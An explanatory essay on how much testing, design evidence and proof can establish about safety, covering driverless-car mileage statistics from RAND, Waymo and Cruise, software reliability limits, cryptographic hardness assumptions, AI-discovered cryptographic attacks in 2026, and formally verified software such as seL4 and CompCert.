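By the statistical rule of three, a hundred trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%. NASA's 24 successful shuttle launches before *Challenger* ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight.

This means that if the rate were higher than 3/*n*, at least 19 out of 20 such tests would have produced a failure. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, as with any search that finds nothing.

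Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a policy research organisation, applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was no more deadly. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

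Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same test takes only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. For this reason, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on the System Safety Mailing List. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Counting crashes is a sensible shortcut if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. They could be less deadly, because the car never speeds, or more deadly, if it mostly hits pedestrians it has failed to recognise.

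### After the first death

A single death refutes the claim that a car will never kill anyone, but not the claim that it kills no more often than human drivers do. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average one death every 92 million miles and have a 10% chance of one in its first 10 million. A first death is evidence at the 5% level that the fleet is less safe than human drivers only if it comes within about 4.7 million miles.

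A death does make the test longer. If *k* people have died, the tester looks for the expected number of deaths, *m*, at which *k* or fewer would have had a 5% chance:

e^(−*m*) (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*^*k*/*k*!) = 0.05

With no deaths, *m* is 3.0, as before. With one death, it is 4.7, and the fleet needs 435 million miles. With two deaths the fleet needs 578 million miles, and with three it needs 711 million. The tester also has to decide beforehand when to stop. A company that extends the test after every death until the results are good enough has a more than 5% chance of passing a car that is no safer than a human driver.

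Driving enough miles without a death shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the cars' fatality rate to within 20%, if that rate were close to the human one. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was safer, and one that was 5% safer would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

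### One failure in a billion hours

Some aircraft software must meet a far stricter limit, with a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour. Human driving at 25 miles per hour has a fatality rate about 270 times that limit. To show that the software meets it, an engineer using the rule of three would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries. After a year without a failure in any of those copies, the engineer could rule out only failure rates more than about 340 times the limit.

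Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered two ways around this and rejected both. One was to track how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and to extrapolate, but that still takes too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. The other was to have separate teams write separate versions of the program. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and they failed independently, two would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that they don't would take about as much testing as the engineer was trying to avoid. The beacons on Air France Flight 447 raised the same problem, since one cause could silence both.

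In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Someone who begins with no idea of a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another *s* hours at

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures, but they give very little confidence about the next billion.

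Flight software may well meet the requirement, but testing alone cannot establish that. Aviation regulators rely largely on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and checked the program. Such evidence can fail too, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Design evidence as a head start

If neither testing nor design evidence is enough alone, the natural step is to combine them. The usual Bayesian method requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has opinions that detailed, and probabilities chosen for convenience can largely determine the result without this being obvious. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation takes the least favourable case consistent with them.

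For example, an assessor might study a car's design and conclude, with probability *θ*, that its fatality rate is no higher than some very low figure *ε*. The aim is to show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, *h*. The least favourable case is that a good design only just meets *ε* and a bad one is only just worse than *h*, because those two are the hardest to tell apart. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver should be no less than

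*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*hn*)]

Let *ε* be a hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is 90% confident in the design needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of the 275 million. One who is 50% confident needs 273 million, so the design evidence saves almost no driving. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no driving at all, which is a reason to be suspicious of such a high starting confidence.

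A death would reduce confidence far more here than in the simple test. A car a hundred times safer than a human driver would have less than a 1% chance of a death in 69 million miles. If one happened, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 95% to about 15% at best. The crash might be consistent with the car being as safe as a human driver, but it would be strong evidence against the belief in exceptional safety that had justified a shorter test.

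The result therefore depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds substantial gains where the design supports strong expectations of safety. It also notes that machine learning, on which driverless cars depend heavily, rules out most established ways of gaining such assurance. A separate emergency brake, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, would be a better reason for confidence than the developer's opinion of its own neural network.

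The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles to come, that the software stays the same and that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. The last assumption is doubtful, since a car that misjudges one foggy junction will probably misjudge the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one did.

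### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, has now driven almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated. According to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance:

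| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The counts for Waymo come from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Both include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

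With only three serious crashes, chance could have made the estimated 95% reduction somewhat too high or too low. A standard 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99%, so the reduction is large even at the low end.

The choice of human benchmark could exaggerate Waymo's advantage. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for the newest human-driven cars. Robotaxis often travel empty, which could also lower their injury count. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off fell by just as much.

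Waymo claims more in its advertising than the data support. In September 2026 it called the evidence "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The 841 is an estimate of crashes avoided, and it would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

People outside Waymo have mostly agreed with the general picture. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. Much less is known about Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. A critic who suspects that another company's cars are dangerous therefore cannot calculate their crash rate.

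The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and a second car then struck and killed the rider. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but both count here because the human rate also includes such deaths. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. With two deaths, the test rules out only rates above 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

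This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts a death in a two-car collision once against the miles of both cars, while here each death counts against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. The large drop in serious injuries makes a large drop in deaths likely, but this inference depends on Bishop's assumption.

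### New software and new roads

The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system, but Waymo keeps changing its cars. The 271 million miles include driving on every software release so far. Waymo says that splitting them by release would leave too little data for each, which is true of deaths but less so of injuries. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had passed 220 million miles by the end of March, so it was driving about four million miles a week that spring. In six weeks, a new release would have about 16 injury crashes at the usual rate. If it doubled that rate, it would have about 32, and the company would notice. But a release that doubled the risk of death could run for months before anyone could tell from the number of deaths.

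Waymo answers that it evaluates each release before deployment and argues its readiness in a safety case, and that a good record on the road is evidence that this process works. This is reasonable, but each release then counts as one trial, and there are far fewer releases than miles. Even if fifty releases in a row had gone well, the rule of three would rule out only a failure rate above 6% per release.

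A recent Waymo software repair may not have worked. The company recalled the software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining the repair on November 6, 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date by which Waymo said every car had the corrected software. The recall filing mentioned no collisions, and incidents without a crash do not appear in the comparison with human drivers.

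Moving to a new city causes a similar problem. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about ten, a record that a fleet no safer than human drivers would almost never achieve by luck. Waymo also had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same record. Atlanta's figure is convincing mainly because of the results in the other cities.

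Borrowing evidence from other cities works only as far as the new place resembles them. The five cities have little snow, but in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in Denver. It was also moving its software to a new model of car. The comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets would have revealed little about how the cars behave at a closed ramp.

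### Cruise and the limits of averages

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

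By then Cruise had driven about five million miles without a human at the wheel. At the rate Waymo uses for San Francisco, human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance. This one crash was therefore consistent with a claim that Cruise's cars injured fewer people than human drivers did, but it disproved the claim that the car would stay still after hitting someone, whatever the average injury rate. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of encountering the flaw in testing, the company would have had to drive three times that distance, or 30 million to 300 million miles.

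The department's other reason for the suspension was that, by its account, Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that the company hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator depends on the company for nearly everything it knows about the cars, so once it finds that the company left out the worst part of one crash, it has to trust the rest of the company's data less, including the favourable averages.

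The suspension put the burden of proof on Cruise, which had to satisfy the department before its cars could return. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the driverless service never resumed.

NHTSA has let Waymo keep driving while it investigates the school bus incidents. Fleet size helps justify treating Waymo differently from Cruise. Cruise's fleet was so small that suspending it could have caused only a few extra crashes a year, even if its cars were much safer than human drivers. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, and if its figures are right, replacing those miles with human driving would add about 40 crashes a year with serious injuries or deaths. As a safe fleet grows, suspending all of it becomes more dangerous. A narrower order, such as keeping the cars off school routes when buses are running, would remove most of the danger from the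 flaw and keep most of the safety benefit.

### The price of waiting for near-perfect cars

The case against a strict burden of proof is that human drivers go on killing people while the designers collect evidence. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, estimated how many. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, within 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives. Releasing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in all the scenarios.

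The early cars' small safety advantage accounts for very few of the lives saved by introducing them early. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 1% of all miles, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year if they were 10% safer and add about 37 if they were 10% more dangerous. The large savings in lives come decades later, because an early start gives people more time to switch and because the model assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more.

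Waymo's experience gives this second assumption only modest support. Understanding AI reported that over the company's first 96 million miles its cars had 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers would have had. Subtracting those miles from the later total leaves a reduction of about 83% for the next 175 million. That is an improvement, though a slow one for nearly three times the experience. (Waymo was also moving into new areas, which may have hidden some of the progress.)

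A more serious difficulty is that nobody could apply the rule. By RAND's own formula, a fleet with a death rate 10% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving the difference. Only a fleet already in wide use could drive that far. A regulator who required proof of even this small advantage would in practice be banning the cars, but without it would have to take the developer's word that they were safer. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. It also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless vehicle company, and says this did not influence the research.

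The study may also underestimate how the public would react. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the industry and so lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between barely better than the average driver and nearly perfect. One crash quickly ended Cruise's service, although the company made matters much worse by how it handled the evidence.

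Waymo's rollout matched neither of the two scenarios. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded city by city, so most of its evidence comes from trips with paying passengers on public roads, and the fleet was small when the least was known about its safety. Starting small limits the harm from a bad mistake. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would injure about eight people in its first million miles, where human drivers would injure fewer than one, and it would have roughly a 10% chance of killing someone before the injuries revealed the danger. But a small fleet is much less likely to expose a flaw like Cruise's, which might not appear for another 100 million miles.

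## Encryption and verified software: failed attacks and mathematical proofs

Miles driven without a crash are good evidence that a car is safe because nobody is arranging the traffic to make it fail. But an attacker chooses a computer's inputs, so a flaw that would never come up by chance can still compromise the system. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a security expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may be able to work one out.

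A long record of ordinary use is weak evidence of security. People trust most encryption because skilled attackers have tried for years to break it and failed. They trust a small but growing amount of software because someone has proved mathematically that it has a specific property.

### What a security proof assumes

One kind of encryption, the one-time pad, can be trusted without a record of failed attacks. It combines a message with a random key of the same length, and in 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that no amount of computing can break it. But the two sides have to share a new key of that length for every message, which is impractical for most purposes.

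Other security proofs are conditional. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published a scheme with a proof that anyone who could decrypt its messages without the key could also factor large numbers (split them into primes). Cryptographers call such a proof a reduction. It shows that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as factoring, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People accept this hardness assumption because mathematicians have long searched without finding a fast method that runs on an ordinary computer. Proving that factoring is hard would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

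Rabin's proof has a limited scope too. It covers an attacker who can only read encrypted messages. An attacker who can also get messages of their choice decrypted can use the same mathematics to recover the key.

A reduction can also be too loose to be very useful. Suppose the best method for the hard problem takes 2^128 steps, and turning an attack on the scheme into a solution to the problem multiplies the work by 2^40. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^88 steps, about a trillionth of the work the problem itself seems to require.

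Reductions still make the designer's burden much lighter. Many schemes can rely on the same few problems, so each failed attack on a problem is evidence for every scheme that relies on it. But somebody has to check each scheme as well as the underlying problem. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for attacks on published schemes and then reviewed the candidates. Eight schemes failed, including an electronic voting protocol that no longer let a coerced voter hide their vote. In every case the flaw was in what had been built on the hardness assumption, and the assumption itself was unaffected.

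### Two flaws that took years to find

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity by exchanging encrypted random numbers. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe published a flaw in it. If Alice starts an ordinary conversation with a dishonest user, that user can use her replies to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. The attack works without breaking the encryption, because one message in the protocol did not name its sender. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding the name.

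Some cryptographers have defended the original protocol by arguing that its designers were worried about outsiders and assumed that legitimate users would be honest. On that reading, Lowe's attack falls outside the safety claim, which would then be true but of little use on any network with even one dishonest user. Needham and Schroeder warned in 1978 that such protocols were prone to subtle errors that normal operation would not reveal.

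After repairing the flaw, Lowe used a computer to search every possible run of the new protocol on a very small network and found no attack. He then proved that an attack on a network of any size would imply an attack on the small one. The finite search therefore covered networks of every size, but only if the encryption itself was perfect.

The second example received far more scrutiny. A large quantum computer could break widely used encryption by factoring numbers quickly, so in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition to choose encryption that would resist one. SIKE, an entry based on a 2011 scheme, survived three rounds, and in early July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a secret key for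 the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack used a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had not thought to apply.

SIKE's security depended on a hidden map between two mathematical curves being hard to find, even for an attacker who has some extra information about the map. The attack needs that extra information. The general problem, in which the attacker doesn't have it, still seems hard, and other schemes still rely on that problem.

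Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a program with no known failures gives a rough estimate of how much confidence SIKE's record justified before the attack, for someone who knew nothing else about it. The formula puts the chance of lasting another *s* years after *t* years without failure at *t* / (*t* + *s*). After eleven years without a break, the scheme had a 92% chance of lasting one more year, but only a 27% chance of lasting another thirty, which is how long some medical records and state secrets need to stay private.

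Years are a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a scheme, though. If attackers put as much skilled effort into the next year as into all the previous years combined, the formula gives the scheme only an even chance of surviving that year. AI is making such a jump in effort realistic. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by a Claude model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, another candidate in NIST's process and a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The attack did not affect any system in use.

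The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this could hardly have come at a better time, because the world is only now choosing its next generation of encryption. Unless AI undermines every hard problem, people will have better reasons to trust the ones that survive.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A hardness assumption is a claim about every possible algorithm, so a single algorithm can refute it. In October 2026 this happened to one of the best-known assumptions in computer science. The problem it concerns, 3-SAT, starts with a list of conditions on *n* variables, each true or false. Each condition involves three variables, and the question is whether any setting of the variables satisfies all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that some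 constant *c* greater than zero exists for which every algorithm needs at least

2^(*cn*)

steps. Each extra variable would then multiply the work by at least a fixed factor on average.

On October 26 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false. It gives an algorithm whose running time, apart from constants and less important factors, grows as

2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

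The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A stronger version of the hypothesis is also false. Researchers had proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard". Those theorems are still correct, but their premise is false, so they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard. The algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, for example, and P versus NP remains open.

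The refutation also has no practical effect on 3-SAT. The fraction in the exponent shrinks so slowly that, ignoring constants, it is still 13% when there are 2^10,000 variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

So the hypothesis was false, but the predictions people had based on it about how long real computers would take were still right. Researchers soon extended the method to some of the lattice problems behind post-quantum encryption, which concern regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Smart (2026) derives such an attack in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a draft that ChatGPT wrote with his prompting, and finds that it would start to help only on astronomically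 large problems.

### Lattices and the undisclosed weaknesses

On November 30 Anthropic published a separate result about lattices. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with a repeating structure that makes them efficient. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure. Outside cryptographers examined the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that enlarging each structured block would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than people had believed. The standards instead increase security by adding more blocks of a fixed size. Against them, the new attack performs far worse than older attacks, which are already impractical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

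CIRG expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing to adopt the standards at the highest security level each application can support. It is somewhat reassured that Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. The group asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, nobody can estimate how likely the search was to find a flaw, and so how much reassurance to take from the attacks it didn't find.

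On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the officials said these were not an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each company had independently found such flaws in algorithms that help secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. They are unrelated to the lattice results and, according to the companies, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

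Not all the widely used algorithms are as strong as cryptographers believed, but the companies have not said which ones are weaker, or by how much. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the algorithms that the NSA told its contractors to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. RSA, the older system based on factoring, was not on the list, and he thinks it might do as a stopgap. Valsorda maintains cryptographic software and his inference is careful, but it is not an official finding.

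NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt those standards faster, starting with the most critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's assurance appears to concern the published lattice work, not the secret findings. The public therefore has to rely mainly on the companies' word and the NSA's continued recommendation that the secret findings do not affect the new standards. NIST is also reviewing whether the older standards are still adequate, and plans to retire them sooner. As recently as October, it had said it would allow them until 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

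Thomas Nicely could publish the division that his Pentium got wrong, and anyone with the same chip could repeat it. Publishing a flaw in encryption also helps attackers. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green observes that a complete attack is easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The companies could convince sceptics without revealing a method by recovering a secret key that somebody else had chosen, if their attacks need little enough computing power. But a public demonstration would show every hostile government which algorithm to study.

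Acting on the warning without seeing the evidence still seems reasonable, because organisations had to switch before quantum computers arrived anyway. Switching some years earlier requires much less proof than abandoning a system they would otherwise keep. But Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

He also cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for any that continued. The shutdown might keep some attacks from leaking, but it would also stop the companies from finding further weaknesses before an adversary does and from building the record of failed attacks that justifies trust in the replacements.

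### Programs that come with a proof

A formal proof about software can avoid hardness assumptions. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and prove that the program meets it on every input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Dijkstra recommended this kind of reasoning from a mechanism's structure when testing every input was impossible.

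The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof, in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always do what the specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, and nobody can take it over by sending it too much data. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof found another 144.

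The proof took about 20 person-years, and its list of assumptions is short enough to check. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language all worked properly. Later work checked the machine code directly for some processors, so the proof no longer depended on the compiler there. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws through which processors compute the right answers but leak secrets through timing. A proof that the code computes the right answers does not rule out such leaks. It also does not protect a customer who configures the kernel to give an untrusted program access to everything.

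Proofs have since become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). Claude first had to repair bugs in some of the libraries. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

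Even if the theorem's limit on input length were only one kilobyte, the proof would rule out memory errors for 10^2,400 inputs, far more than anyone could test. Attackers have exploited such errors for decades. But the proof does not cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or whatever a customer builds from the library. A library with no memory errors can also return the wrong answer every time. The seL4 proof is stronger in this respect, because it covers what the kernel does as well as some things it can never do.

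It matters little that an AI model wrote the proofs, because a proof checker rejects false steps however biased or careless the author is. By contrast, the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case wanted to believe that the aircraft was safe, and their bias affected every page. In a checked proof, bias or carelessness can affect only the choice of theorem, which people still need to review. Green notes that such proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, which often takes an expert to judge. For the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, although its bound was slightly weaker than the one in the paper.

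### Where the bugs were

Two groups have looked for bugs in verified software. Xuejun Yang and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), generated random C programs, compiled each with different compilers, and checked whether the compiled versions gave the same results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

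One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct. The researchers found six mistranslations in its front end, which the proof did not cover. CompCert also produced an instruction containing a number too large to fit, because its mathematical model of the processor left out the limit on the number's size. But the researchers could not find any mistranslations in the parts the proof covered, although they found them in the corresponding parts of every other compiler. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time on the search, and the latest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could no longer find mistranslations.

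Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), examined three formally verified research systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on results. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications. Two were in the verification tools, and one of those bugs could make a tool accept an incorrect program. In more than eight months of work, they found no errors in the verified protocols.

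These studies are strong evidence that formal proofs do what their authors claim. The researchers searched hard and found no bugs in the verified parts, using methods that found many in nearby code. The studies are equally good evidence that a "formally verified" label is not enough, because all three systems in the second study had serious bugs. A buyer needs to know which parts the proof covers and what it assumes about the rest.

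CompCert's developer responded to some of the reports by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. This was a much better repair than AECL's for the Therac-25 because it ruled out a class of errors, including any the researchers had not found.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky's dialogue is about designing systems so that less can go wrong. Coral, the security expert, says that a programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks each one. Someone with a "security mindset" also tries to write a short argument for why the system is safe, and to remove as many assumptions from that argument as possible.

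Her main example is a website that has to check users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that somebody will steal the password file, so they put it in a protected part of the disk. They might then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover every password, and an attacker might get it to do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places would not help much. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million, but a 1% chance of a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk would keep the true risk at 1% or more, however many keys there were.

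A better solution is for the site to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Stealing the file no longer reveals the passwords directly, so the argument for the site's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

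Removing one assumption leaves others. A thief can still guess passwords, hash the guesses and look for matches. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, and at ten billion guesses a second a thief could try them all in 21 seconds. With a deliberately slow hash function that allowed only 10,000 guesses a second, this would take eight months. Coral would therefore also protect the file, in case the hash function is secretly broken, and add random data to each password before hashing it. She also concedes that relying on two true assumptions is better than relying on one false one.

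In the dialogue, Coral places the burden of proof on those who claim a system is safe. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who learns that some input crashes the system may ask for a demonstration that an attacker could use it to steal data. Coral thinks the crash alone is enough, because it shows that the designers were wrong about how their system behaves. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole. The Therac-20's blown fuses were harmless, but the same software error caused the deaths in Texas, which suggests that Coral is at least partly right. Following up every harmless failure is expensive, though, and a company with thousands of known bugs still has to decide which to fix first.

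Critics have objected more to the conclusions Yudkowsky draws from the hashing example than to the example itself. Coral suggests that many people may never be able to think in this deeper way. One reader, who had just taken a university course in computer security, thought the evidence for this was weak. The exam scores had a single peak, rather than the two one would expect if students either had the talent or lacked it. The dialogue also quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier on how hard the mindset is to teach, but Schneier's next sentence introduces a professor who was trying to teach it. The reader suspected that the two kinds of thinking lie on a continuum.

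The same reader argued that most companies lack even ordinary paranoia and would benefit greatly from it. At one company, attackers exploited a page on which an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the version that removes malicious code. Searching the company's code for the standard function would have found the mistake.

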